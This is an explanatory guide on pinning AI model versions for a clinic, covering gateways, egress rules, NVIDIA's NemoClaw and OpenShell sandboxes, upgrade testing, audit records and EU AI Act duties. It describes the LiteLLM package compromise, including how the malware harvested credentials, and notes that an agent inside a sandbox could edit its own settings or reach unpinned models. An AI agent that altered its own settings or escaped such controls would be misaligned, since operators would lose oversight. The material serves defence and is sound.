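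The safest form of egress control blocks every outside address except those on a short list. A list of forbidden providers would always be incomplete, because new resellers keep appearing. The clinic's gateway needs to reach the letter model's provider, and the notes server needs no outside address. Office computers need the web, so the clinic can block the best-known chatbots on them but not every chatbot.

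OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA, applies such rules to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs. It runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes rules that specify both the outside host and the program that may contact it, so that Git can reach GitHub but a script cannot. OpenShell hashes each program on first use and refuses its connections if the file later changes. This check does not detect changes made before the first use.

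Network rules can also limit the method and path of each web request, but that isn't enough to enforce a pin, because most model APIs expect the model identifier in the request body. The rules can allow or block a provider's API, but distinguishing between its models requires a gateway.

Exceptions weaken the block over time. When an agent in OpenShell tries an unlisted address, the operator can approve it, and the approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Ready-made rule sets can also allow more than their names suggest. The one for Hugging Face allows model downloads, but also requests to Hugging Face's inference router, which passes prompts to hosted models. A rule set for personal use lets any program in the sandbox reach almost any address on the two standard web ports. An engineer should check each rule set for model hosts before adding it.

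### Provider keys

A provider identifies and bills its customers by API key. The clinic should store that key only at the gateway and give each of its programs a separate gateway key. A script with a gateway key cannot log in to the provider, even if someone opens the network by mistake. The clinic still needs the network block because an employee may have a personal key, or an agent may find one in an old file. For this reason, NVIDIA advises operators not to add model providers to OpenShell's network rules.

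This arrangement also makes the gateway the best target for a thief, since it holds the keys and sees the text of every request.

### Permitted models, logs and refusals

The clinic's list could look like this, with invented names:

| Route | Permitted model | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | `letter-model-2026-09-01` | Retry, then use `backup-model-2026-06-15`, then return an error |
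| Notes | `notes-model`, with the digest of its manifest | Retry, then return an error |

The backup is on the list because the clinic has tested it on the same prompts as the letter model and has agreed terms with its provider. The notes route has no backup because any other model would run on someone else's machine.

The gateway should match model names exactly. A rule that allowed every name beginning with `gpt-5.6` would admit three OpenAI models and the alias `gpt-5.6`, which OpenAI can point to a different model.

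When a program asks for an unlisted model, the gateway can reject the request or replace the name with a permitted one. Replacement keeps the program running, but the program's own records will name a model that did not produce the response. Rejection is better for the clinic because the engineer who wrote the program will find out about the mistake.

The log needs to include the model name the program requested, the identifier sent, the address that received the request, the version returned and the reason for any retry. The provider returns the version with its answer, so it already has the text by the time the gateway detects a mismatch, but the gateway can still withhold the answer from the program.

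If no permitted model is available, the gateway should return a clear error. Some programs respond to an error by trying another provider themselves, and the network block should make that attempt fail.

### How a gateway loses a pin

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute and reject the rest. Many gateways can send a rejected request to the next model on a fallback list, which keeps the service running at busy times. Pinning remains effective only if every model on that list is pinned, tested and allowed to receive the data on that route. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a related option in its software for routing model requests, which picks the first available provider. With such a setting, the provider that receives a patient's letter, for example, can depend on which company has spare capacity.

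Some routers send each request to the cheapest model they expect to handle it. NVIDIA (2026) described an experimental one on the project page for NemoClaw, a package built on OpenShell. A small model estimated how likely each model in a pool was to answer correctly. With the default tolerance of 0.20, the router could pick a cheaper model whose estimate was up to 20 percentage points below the best. For example, it would pick a smaller, cheaper model with an estimate of 76% over a larger one with 95%.

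NVIDIA has since retired that router and released another, Switchyard. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*, NVIDIA claims that Switchyard cuts costs by 74% compared with using only a frontier model, with a 6% loss of accuracy. The same loss would lower the pass rate for the clinic's letters from 95% to about 89%, a bigger drop than the one its 430 test prompts are meant to detect. The clinic could accept such a router only after testing every model the router can choose, and would also have to pin the router's version and settings.

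A reseller may send requests for the same model identifier to different hosts. In the Gemini experiment on OpenRouter, two routes that reported the same dated version behaved differently. The clinic's list should therefore pair each identifier with the address that will receive it. If the reseller lets customers choose a fixed host, the gateway should set one.

An engineer can define an alias at the gateway, such as `letters`, and map it to a snapshot. Changing the model then takes one edit instead of one in every program. But anyone who can make that edit can move every program to another model, and the programs' own logs will still show `letters`.

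If nobody chooses a model, the gateway's software uses its default. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) records that version 0.0.137 of NemoClaw changed the default for new set-ups that use NVIDIA's hosted models, but left explicit choices unchanged. An engineer who had accepted the old default and later rebuilt the system from scratch could therefore get a different model without deciding to change it.

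### When 2% of requests fall back

Suppose the clinic's gateway has a fallback setting that covers both routes, and the fallback is an unlisted model at another company. If 2% of requests fall back, an untested model answers 2,000 requests a month. With the detector from the previous section, which finds 95% of sensitive requests and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, they divide as follows:

| Intended model | Requests a month | Fall back (2%) | Sensitive requests among them |
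|---|---|---|---|
| Notes model | 14,250 | 285 | 95 |
| Letter model | 85,750 | 1,715 | 5 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

The first row shows the worse failure. The detector worked and the router chose the clinic's own server, but the fallback then sent 95 patients' requests to a company that should never have received them. The other five had already got past the detector and would have gone to the letter model's provider, and now a second company has them.

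Failures are rarely spread this evenly. If the notes server were down for one day, about 475 requests would fall back, and about 158 of them would be sensitive.

The clinic's quality tests would probably not reveal the problem. If the fallback model's letters passed 80% of the time instead of 95%, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.3 points, to 94.7%. Detecting that drop would take about 85,000 prompts per version, by the earlier formula for test sizes. A test that runs at night, when no one is hitting a rate limit, might never reach the fallback model. Searching the gateway's log for unlisted identifiers would find all 2,000 requests in seconds.

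Removing the fallback from the notes route would leave 285 requests a month, or about ten a day, waiting for a retry. Most rate limits clear quickly, and doctors can read the notes themselves during a longer outage.

### A launch in NemoClaw and OpenShell

NemoClaw combines version checks, digests and controlled routes in one system. It installs OpenShell, creates a sandbox and sets up an agent inside it, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Its settings come in a package called the blueprint, which defines the sandbox, its network rules and its choice of models. NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* divides the blueprint's part of a launch into five stages:

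1. **Resolve.** NemoClaw finds the blueprint and checks its version against the versions of OpenShell and the agent that it supports.
2. **Verify.** It compares the blueprint's digest with an expected value.
3. **Plan.** It works out what to create or change, including the gateway, the sandbox, the model route and the network rules.
4. **Apply.** It runs the OpenShell commands that carry out the plan.
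5. **Status.** It reports the result.

According to NVIDIA's *How It Works*, NemoClaw checks the digest before it changes any resources it manages. It also rejects development builds of OpenShell and versions outside a permitted range. For installations it manages itself, it requires exactly OpenShell version 0.0.116. It then selects a fixed sandbox image for the installed release and the machine's processor type, and stops if the information about available images is incomplete or inconsistent. During set-up it registers the provider's key with OpenShell, and the sandbox receives only a placeholder.

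These checks cover different things:

| Part | What NemoClaw or OpenShell checks | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell itself | Version number and, on Linux, the install location | A version number does not identify exact bytes |
| Blueprint | Digest | Files that the agent changes after launch |
| Standard sandbox image | Fixed image reference | Images the user builds |
| Programs that use the network | SHA-256 digest on first use | Changes made before that |
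| Hosted model | Provider and, on one of two routes, the model name | Weights and serving stack |

The blueprint's digest can pin the name of a model the blueprint specifies, but not the weights behind that name. For the clinic's notes model, the engineer would still need the manifest and the start-up check.

The second stage adds little protection if the expected digest comes in the same download as the blueprint. An early version of NVIDIA's *Architecture* documentation lists a file for checking digests, `verify.ts`. The current list of the blueprint runner's source files doesn't include it, so the check may have moved elsewhere in the program. An engineer can test whether the check still runs by changing one character in a spare copy of the blueprint and trying to launch it.

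The usual installation command downloads a script from NVIDIA's website and runs it immediately, before any of these checks take place. A cautious engineer would save the script, read it and record its digest before running it.

### One request through OpenShell

Suppose an agent in the sandbox asks for a summary of a letter. On OpenShell's shared route, the agent sends the request to `inference.local`, an address that exists only inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* gives an example in which the agent asks for a model called `anything` and supplies the key `unused`. OpenShell then handles the request as follows:

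1. It checks that the request has a form the chosen provider supports, and denies it otherwise.
2. It removes the agent's key and any headers that are not on a short list.
3. It replaces `anything` with the model name that the operator has configured.
4. It adds the real key and forwards the request to the configured provider.

Ubuntu's *Use inference snaps in OpenShell*, a separate guide, also describes how the model name is replaced. On this route, an agent cannot override the pin by requesting another model.

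Every sandbox on an OpenShell gateway uses the same provider and model for this route, regardless of what the letter contains, so a patient's note goes to the same place as a letter about opening hours. If the operator changes the model, running sandboxes switch to the new one within about five seconds, so only a few people should have permission to change it.

The clinic could not put both its letter model and its notes model behind one such route. It could run two OpenShell gateways, or it could point the route at its own gateway, which would choose a model based on the text. OpenShell accepts any provider with an OpenAI-compatible API, so the second option should work.

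NemoClaw now has a second route. NVIDIA's older guide, *About Inference Routing*, describes only `inference.local`, but new set-ups with NVIDIA's hosted models and several other providers connect the sandbox to the provider's address. OpenShell still replaces the placeholder with the real key and limits the host, method, path and program. For NVIDIA's service, the agent can request chat answers and list the available models.

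NVIDIA does not list the model name among the limits on this second route, so an agent that changed its own settings might reach another model at the same provider. An engineer who relies on this route should test it by requesting a different model from inside the sandbox. If the request succeeds, the clinic needs a restriction on the provider's side, such as a key that works for only one model, if the provider offers one.

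### NVIDIA's promotional claims

NVIDIA's announcement of OpenShell calls the component that handles these requests a privacy router. NVIDIA writes that it "keeps sensitive context on-device with local open models" and uses frontier models only when policy allows. In the technical documentation, however, the operator chooses one fixed model, rather than the router recognising sensitive text and deciding where to send it. Sensitive text stays on the device if the operator chose a local model, and so does all other text on that route.

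NVIDIA's question-and-answer page *Which agent sandbox routes all inference to a local model* (2026) is more careful. It states that prompts never reach a cloud provider when the operator has configured a local model and the network rules don't allow outside model hosts. Both conditions are necessary. Using the address `inference.local` doesn't show that they are met, because it can also route to OpenAI.

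The claims about digests go further than the documentation supports. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026) describes the blueprint as a Python program, as the early design did, but the current documentation describes a package of YAML settings. The digest check covers the time between publication and launch. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's security guide, *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, an agent could by default edit its own settings after launch. NemoClaw stored a hash of those settings where the agent could change it, and the guide warned that this hash was "not a tamper-proof trust anchor". The guide also listed the risk that requests could be redirected to an attacker's server. The network rules might stop such a request, which is another reason to keep them narrow.

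The pinned digest stops an attacker who replaces the sandbox image in the registry without changing the blueprint. An attacker who could change the blueprint could also change the digest in it, and the security guide notes that the digest rule does not apply to images the user builds. NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* (2026) therefore overstates the protection when it calls silent replacement of the image "impossible".

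#### Alpha software

NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026 and said that spring that it was not ready for production. In the release notes, NVIDIA still calls it an early preview at version 0.0.145, which followed an update to an October version of OpenClaw. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as alpha software for one developer with one environment and one gateway.

The design also changes quickly. In a few recent releases, NVIDIA retired the cost-based router and switched on reports to its servers about completed installation and management operations. An operator can turn the reports off with a setting, but the sandbox's network rules don't cover them because they come from NemoClaw's installer and command-line program, which run outside the sandbox. The clinic could try NemoClaw with invented patient data, but it should not use it with real patient data yet. The design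 is still worth copying, especially the placeholder keys and the replacement of model names outside the agent's reach.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the gateway program LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the added code searched the computer for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and read the environment variables, where programs often keep API keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, which looks official but does not belong to the project.

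In version 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the code could run on an affected computer even if nobody used LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the release to PyPI, found that the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters.

The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded the packages directly, without changing the source code on GitHub. LiteLLM believes its publishing credentials were stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran in its build system and that attackers had compromised earlier. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies the Trivy scan as the point of entry. LiteLLM's account was still marked as an active investigation at the end of March.

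Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to English health organisations, puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check. An organisation checking whether it was exposed should use the longest of these periods.

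How an organisation installed LiteLLM that day made the difference:

| Installation on 24 March | Result |
|---|---|
| `pip install litellm`, no version given | Could receive a malicious version |
| Another package that installs LiteLLM without a fixed version | Could receive a malicious version |
| Version 1.82.6 or earlier, not upgraded | Unaffected |
| The project's official Docker image | Unaffected, because it pins its dependencies |

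A pin to an older version was enough here. But as with the Mir2k files, a pin made that morning would have locked in the malicious version. The clinic should therefore extend its waiting rule to gateway releases, except for urgent security fixes.

In response, LiteLLM published SHA-256 digests for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and compared the contents of each with the source code on GitHub. Such a comparison would have exposed the malicious packages, because they contained extra code that was not on GitHub. LiteLLM has also signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0, and it recommends fetching the public key by a commit hash instead of a release tag.

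Egress control would have limited the damage. If a clinic's gateway had been able to reach only the letter provider and the notes server, it could not have sent the stolen keys to `models.litellm.cloud`. The clinic would still have had to replace every key on the machine, since the code might have sent them out another way.

### Pins and hashes for the gateway and the detector

The clinic should treat the gateway as it treats the notes model. It can run the software from a container image named by digest, or install LiteLLM and all its dependencies in hash-checking mode. The Trivy case shows that build tools need pinning too. The gateway's configuration file also needs a digest, because one edited line could add a fallback or switch off the detector.

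The detector is a model, so it needs its own pinned revision and manifest. The fake Privacy Filter shows that attackers imitate this kind of model. The detector's threshold and list of data types belong in the same record. If an unplanned update reduced the detection rate from 95% to 80%, the number of sensitive requests sent to the cloud would rise from 250 to 1,000 a month, and no error message would appear.

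A small test can catch this. When the clinic approves the detector, the engineer saves 20 invented notes that it flags correctly. Every hour, the gateway runs them through the detector and checks that all 20 would go to the notes model. If a changed detector missed 15% of such notes, it would miss at least one of the 20 about 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰). The engineer should also stop the detector once on a test copy of the gateway and check that requests stay on the clinic's server.

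## Changing a pinned version and keeping the record

The clinic has pinned its letter model, notes model, detector and gateway, and it will eventually have to change all of those pins. A pin preserves the flaws of the pinned version. A clinic that had stayed on llama-cpp-python 0.2.71 would still be running the code that let a malicious chat template start Python programs. An old model also remains vulnerable to attacks that fail against newer ones. Retirement eventually forces a change, sometimes with only 60 days' notice, and a clinic that has not tested a new version for a year will have little practice at switching.

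The longer a customer keeps a pinned version, the more changes arrive together at the next upgrade. Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A customer who kept the first until the autumn and then moved to the fifth would have taken on the changes from four releases at once. FINOS's *Model Version Pinning* treats a pin as a way to control upgrades, not to avoid them.

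### The case for automatic updates

The case for updating at once is strongest for security filters. Attackers keep finding inputs that get past any given filter, so a filter that isn't updated protects its users less and less. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco releases the filters it sells for detecting attacks on language models.

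Automatic updates also suit an organisation with nobody to run tests. A provider can test a new model on far more examples than a clinic could write. But the provider has never seen the clinic's letters, and *Test Before You Deploy* points out that release notes describe general improvements, not how an update affects a particular customer's formats and rules.

Cisco releases pattern rules to its customers quickly because their effect on what gets blocked is easy to predict. It takes several days to weeks to release a new detection model, since a retrained model may block requests that the old one allowed. The clinic can divide its updates the same way, applying pattern rules and urgent security fixes within a day or so and putting new models through a full procedure every few months.

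### The candidate and its regression tests

The procedure starts with one exact candidate version, identified by a snapshot name for the letter model, or by a commit hash and a checked manifest for the notes model. The engineer installs it beside the current version, which stays unchanged. Cisco never edits a filter it has deployed, so rolling back only requires sending requests to the old one again.

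The candidate first answers the clinic's 430 task prompts as a regression test, to find tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends sorting such prompts by risk and setting a separate limit for each group, because a good average can hide one failing group. For a programming assistant, it suggests requiring a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect formatting of structured data and no security violations.

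Its small trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models found that kind of uneven damage. Database and login code stayed consistent across versions, while tasks with a strict output format failed more often. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. The researchers ran the prompts by hand on Anthropic's website, so the trial shows the kinds of failure to expect but is weak evidence of how often they happen.

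They also chose their limits by intuition, but a limit should be based on a calculation of its error rates. If a candidate's true pass rate is exactly 95%, a rule that requires a score above 95% will reject it about half the time. If the clinic instead tests each version on 430 prompts and rejects a candidate that scores more than two percentage points below the old version, it will reject an equally good candidate about 9% of the time and accept one that is five points worse about 5% of the time.

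If the clinic uses a hosted model to mark the letters, it can check the marking with a method from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). Before each comparison, the marking model scores a fixed anchor set of answers that people have already labelled. If its scores for this set have changed, the marking model is no longer the same, and the engineer should resolve that before attributing any change in scores to the candidate.

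The system prompt needs the same treatment as a model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that tiny prompt edits, which developers often regard as harmless tidying, can suddenly break the format of the answers. The engineer should therefore change the model first while keeping the old prompt, then edit the prompt separately if the candidate model needs it.

### Copied traffic and the drift statistic

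Invented prompts test only the cases someone thought of, so the next stage uses real letter requests. In this stage, which engineers call shadow mode, the gateway sends each request to the current version and a copy to the candidate. Staff see only the current version's letter, and the gateway stores the candidate's for comparison. If the candidate runs at a second provider, that provider would need the same approval as the first before it received any copies. The candidate must not be able to act on a request, for example by sending an email.

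The two sets of answers allow the clinic to calculate the drift statistic from *RADE*, the share of requests whose outcome type differs between versions:

*D* = probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome type that version *t* gives request *x*. With invented figures for 500 copied requests, the comparison might look like this:

| Current version | Candidate wrote the letter | Candidate refused | Candidate asked for information |
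|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 462 | 3 | 12 |
| Refused | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Asked for information | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The outcome changed for 3 + 12 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 26 requests, so *D* is 26/500, or 5.2%. Comparing only the totals would have missed most of these changes, because the current version wrote 477 letters and the candidate 472.

The candidate is better if the twelve new questions concern requests that left out the appointment date and the current version had been making dates up. The six letters that the current version refused to write might be harmless letters about contraception or letters that nobody should send, so a doctor has to read them. The 462 requests for which both versions wrote a letter still need the task checks.

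Some outcomes would change even if the clinic ran the current version twice, as 36 of 100 did in the Gemini experiment. The clinic should therefore send the 500 requests to the current version again. If 11 outcomes differ between those two runs, chance accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.2 points.

In Guo's study, two releases in one product line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, reviewed the same 22 submissions to a machine-learning conference with the same instructions. The verdict changed for 15 of them (68%), always from accept to reject. Rerunning either version changed one verdict.

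Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%, while human reviewers gave accepting scores in 31% of their reviews. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not close the gap. On 57 other papers, however, the two versions' rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. An organisation that only ranked the papers would therefore have noticed much less change than one that accepted everything above a fixed score. Guo concludes that anyone who uses such a threshold has to check it against human decisions for every model version. The clinic's detector needs the same check, because an update could change the share of requests that its threshold sends to the cloud.

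### A small share of live traffic

In the last stage, staff receive some letters written by the candidate model. The clinic handles about 10,000 requests in three days. If the gateway sends the candidate letter requests equal to 5% of that total, the candidate writes about 500 letters. The gateway should assign each conversation to one model, so that a doctor who asks for a shorter version gets it from the model that wrote the original.

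If staff check these 500 letters and 500 from the current version, the clinic has an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the pass rate from 95% to about 90.4%. Smaller falls will often go unseen, and so will rare errors:

| Rate of a serious error | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 letters | Letters affected each month after a full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 860 |
| 1 in 500 | 63% | about 170 |
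| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 86 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 9 |

Even if the trial turns up no serious error, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or about 500 letters a month. This is the usual 95% upper limit after 500 clean results (3 divided by 500). A three-day trial also misses weekly and month-end events, and a type of letter that makes up 1% of the work would appear only about five times. The live trial does add evidence of how staff react. They may find the candidate's letters correct but too long, or may stop reading them carefully.

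Copied traffic is better for finding rare errors because no patient is exposed to them. The clinic could copy all of its letter requests for three days, about 8,600 in total. At a drift of 5.2%, a doctor would have about 450 changed outcomes to read.

### A decision rule and a way back

The clinic should write down what will count as success before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a team that has spent two weeks on a new model will find reasons to accept a slightly disappointing one. Its rule might be:

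| Stage | Go on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 430 task prompts | The pass rate is at most two points below the current version's, and every risk group meets its own limit | Reject the candidate, or change the prompt and start again |
| 500 copied requests | A doctor who has read every changed outcome finds no new kind of dangerous error | Reject the candidate |
| 500 live letters | The pass rate is at most two points below the current version's after three days | Return to the current version |

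A wrong medicine or a wrong patient's name in a live letter should pause the trial immediately but not end it automatically. If the current version makes such an error once in 1,000 letters, an automatic rule would end 39% of trials of an equally good candidate. The engineer can send the same request to the current version several times to see whether it makes the same mistake.

Returning the letter model to its old version (a rollback) takes one edit at the gateway. The engineer should test this before the trial starts, and FINOS also asks for a tested rollback plan. Rolling back the notes model requires its old files, its old software image and the old manifest's digest in the start-up settings. The server refuses an older model without that digest, so somebody has to approve the rollback. Afterwards, staff can use the gateway's log to list the letters that the candidate version wrote,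 which they may need to check again.

### Withdrawing a version at once

There may be no time for any of this when a provider announces a leak or a scan finds a hidden program in a model file, as Düzgün's scan did with the Mir2k repositories. The clinic should name someone on each shift who can withdraw a version without a meeting. That person removes it from the gateway's list, so that letter requests go to the backup and notes requests fail. No testing is needed in the first hour, because the clinic moves only to a model it has already approved or to no model at all.

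If the detector starts to miss patient numbers, the engineer can add a pattern rule as an urgent fix. The rule keeps any text with a number of that shape on the notes server. It can send some harmless letters to the wrong model but cannot send a patient's note out. Swanda and colleagues use pattern rules this way, to cover a gap while they retrain the model.

If the clinic must adopt an untested version, for instance because only the newest release has a security fix, the clinic can first test that version on a short set of its most dangerous prompts and finish the remaining tests within a week. The emergency approval should expire after that week so that it doesn't become permanent through neglect.

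### When the old version no longer exists

Engineers can roll back a hosted model only while the provider still runs the old version. According to Google's changelog of 8 October 2026, requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now go to `gemini-3.8-flash`. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google discloses this in the changelog but not in the model's responses. An engineer who went back to `gemini-3.7-flash` after that date would see no error and would still get answers from the newer model. When Google redirected its March preview in 2025, the version field did show the new name. A gateway that relies on that field could miss the 2026 redirect, so somebody has to read the changelog as well.

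The engineer should check the old version's shutdown date before starting. If the tests take a week, the copied and live stages take three days each, and the clinic wants to be able to return to the old version for 30 days afterward, the change needs 43 days. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 17 days to choose a candidate.

While the old version still runs, the clinic should save its answers to the 430 prompts and to the copied requests, because nobody can produce them afterwards. If the new version performs poorly and the old one is no longer available, the clinic can look for a cloud platform that still offers the old one, switch to the backup, adjust the prompt, or have staff write letters by hand until a better model appears. The notes model does not have this problem as long as the clinic keeps the model's files and the software that ran them.

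### A record of what answered a request

Suppose a patient complains in March about a letter from 9 December. To find out what wrote it, the clinic needs two linked records. The first describes everything in force at one time, and the engineer writes a new one at every change. This one has invented values and shortened digests:

```
release 14          in force from 2026-12-07
letter model        letter-model-2026-09-01, API version 2026-08-15
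notes model         manifest a3f10c88, serving image 5be07d21
prompts             letters 9d27e640, notes 41c8b3fa
detector            manifest 77aa195c, threshold 0.35
gateway             image c60e82d4, configuration 1f93a7b0
tests               2026-12-04, 412 of 430 letters passed, report e8d5062b
approved by         duty engineer, Dr Lindqvist
```

The second is the gateway's log, with one short entry for each request:

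```
2026-12-09 10:42:17   request 58213   release 14   from letter-tool
detector              nothing found, route letters
sent to               letter-model-2026-09-01 at api.provider.example
returned              letter-model-2026-09-01, no retries
```

The engineer looks up request 58213, sees that it used release 14, and can list the prompt, filter settings and test results that applied to the patient's letter. Recording only a name such as "the letter model" would not be enough, because a changed prompt or threshold can alter the outcome as much as a new model can. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes an unpinned model name as a code defect and recommends saving the exact identifier with the other details of each run. FINOS also calls for a record of the version behind every transaction, an inventory of all models in use with an owner for each, and regular audits that compare the recorded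 versions with the inventory.

The engineer cannot reproduce the letter from the record, because sampling would probably give a different one. The record's only evidence of what ran on the provider's machines is the provider's own statement. For a summary by the notes model, the engineer can also load the same files with the same software.

Release records contain no patient data, so the clinic can keep them indefinitely. The clinic should store the text of requests and answers, which can contain patient data, separately on its own server and delete it when its retention rules require.

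### Bills of materials and drift-audit files

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in one version of a library, an organisation can search its lists for that version instead of inspecting every computer. CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023, and people call a list that uses it an ML-BOM. The entry for the clinic's notes model could begin like this, with a shortened digest:

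```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "notes-20b",
  "version": "7c1e09b4d2f85a6630be91c47fd2a8e5139b60fc",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a91f04c7e2b85d20..." } ]
}
```

The format can also include a model card, which describes the model's training, intended use and limits. It can list outside services that a program calls, so the clinic could list its letter model as one, with its exact identifier and address but no digest.

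Someone has to add that entry by hand. Most tools build the list from the packages that a program installs, and the blog post *AI Model APIs Are Software Dependencies You Can't See, Pin, or Track* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that no package manager installs a hosted model. A clinic's bill of materials could therefore look complete but omit the model that writes most of its letters. The list describes what the clinic deployed, so it complements the request log but cannot replace it. The engineer can generate a new list for each release and save its digest in the release record.

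A bill of materials does not help anyone notice that a hosted model now behaves differently. A position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes a small package for that purpose, the drift-audit artifact. Researchers whose main results depend on a hosted model would publish three things with their paper:

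- a few probes that check invariants, meaning properties that every correct answer should have, such as a valid data format or a refusal of a particular request;
- a machine-readable record of the model and settings they used;
- a script that runs the probes again at a limited cost.

The proposal includes the testable predictions that results would replicate more reliably and that people would find the cause sooner when they did not. The paper also includes a request that providers publish machine-readable changelogs, which would make the package easier to maintain.

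The clinic could build the same thing in a day. Its probes might check that a letter contains the patient's name and the required headings, and that the model declines to change a dose. Checking an invariant doesn't require saved answers from the old version, so these probes still work after a provider has shut that version down. But they catch only the faults they test for, and a handful of probes is too few to detect a small decline in quality.

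### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to some version changes, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules, as amended this year, apply to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. An assistant that drafts appointment letters is unlikely to count as high-risk. One that summarises notes for treatment decisions might count as a medical device, and the clinic should take legal advice on that before August 2028.

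The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) did not foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. The Commission's online text of that article does not yet include the July 2026 amendment, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check the consolidated version.

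The Act's text does not settle whether a new model version is a substantial modification. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Microsoft and Apple, considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and significantly alters the tool's accuracy. In its analysis, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. A developer therefore has a reason to describe its upgrade procedure in that assessment, including the tests and limits that a new version must meet. It is still unclear how much change such a plan can cover. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification,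 and a Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, still shows them as expected.

CERRE also describes a case that the definition handles badly. A hospital uses one system to score a patient's risk before an operation and another to raise alarms on the ward, with alarm thresholds that depend on the score. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The alarm system may still perform worse, because it now receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on. A hospital should therefore rerun the tests of every system that uses a model's output, whatever the legal status of the change.

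The duties also depend on who makes the change. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system. The provider need not be the company that hosts the model. If the clinic bought a high-risk assistant and then made a substantial modification itself, for example by replacing the model, it would become the provider and have to arrange the new assessment.

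As a deployer, the clinic would have lighter duties under *Article 26*. It would have to monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk, it would have to stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An emergency procedure and a request log would cover much of this.

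Under the Act's transition rule, according to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have their own rule. An organisation might therefore delay a sensible upgrade to stay outside the Act.

### Voluntary guidance

No law requires the clinic to follow the rest. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary and general. It recommends that organisations plan for change management, incident response and recovery after deployment, and have a way to switch off a system that no longer behaves as intended. It does not prescribe a share of live traffic or a number of test prompts. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes the supply chain, and recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory as a bill of materials and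 checking model files by signature and hash.

FINOS gives the most specific advice on versions. It recommends trying each new version on a small share of live traffic, known as a canary release, and recording why each version was chosen. It also lists terms that a financial institution should seek from its suppliers, including detailed release notes, early notice of retirement, a place to test new versions, and a promise not to force updates on production systems. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a clinic that buys its letter model through a standard online contract will probably get the same notice as other customers, so it has a greater need for a tested backup.
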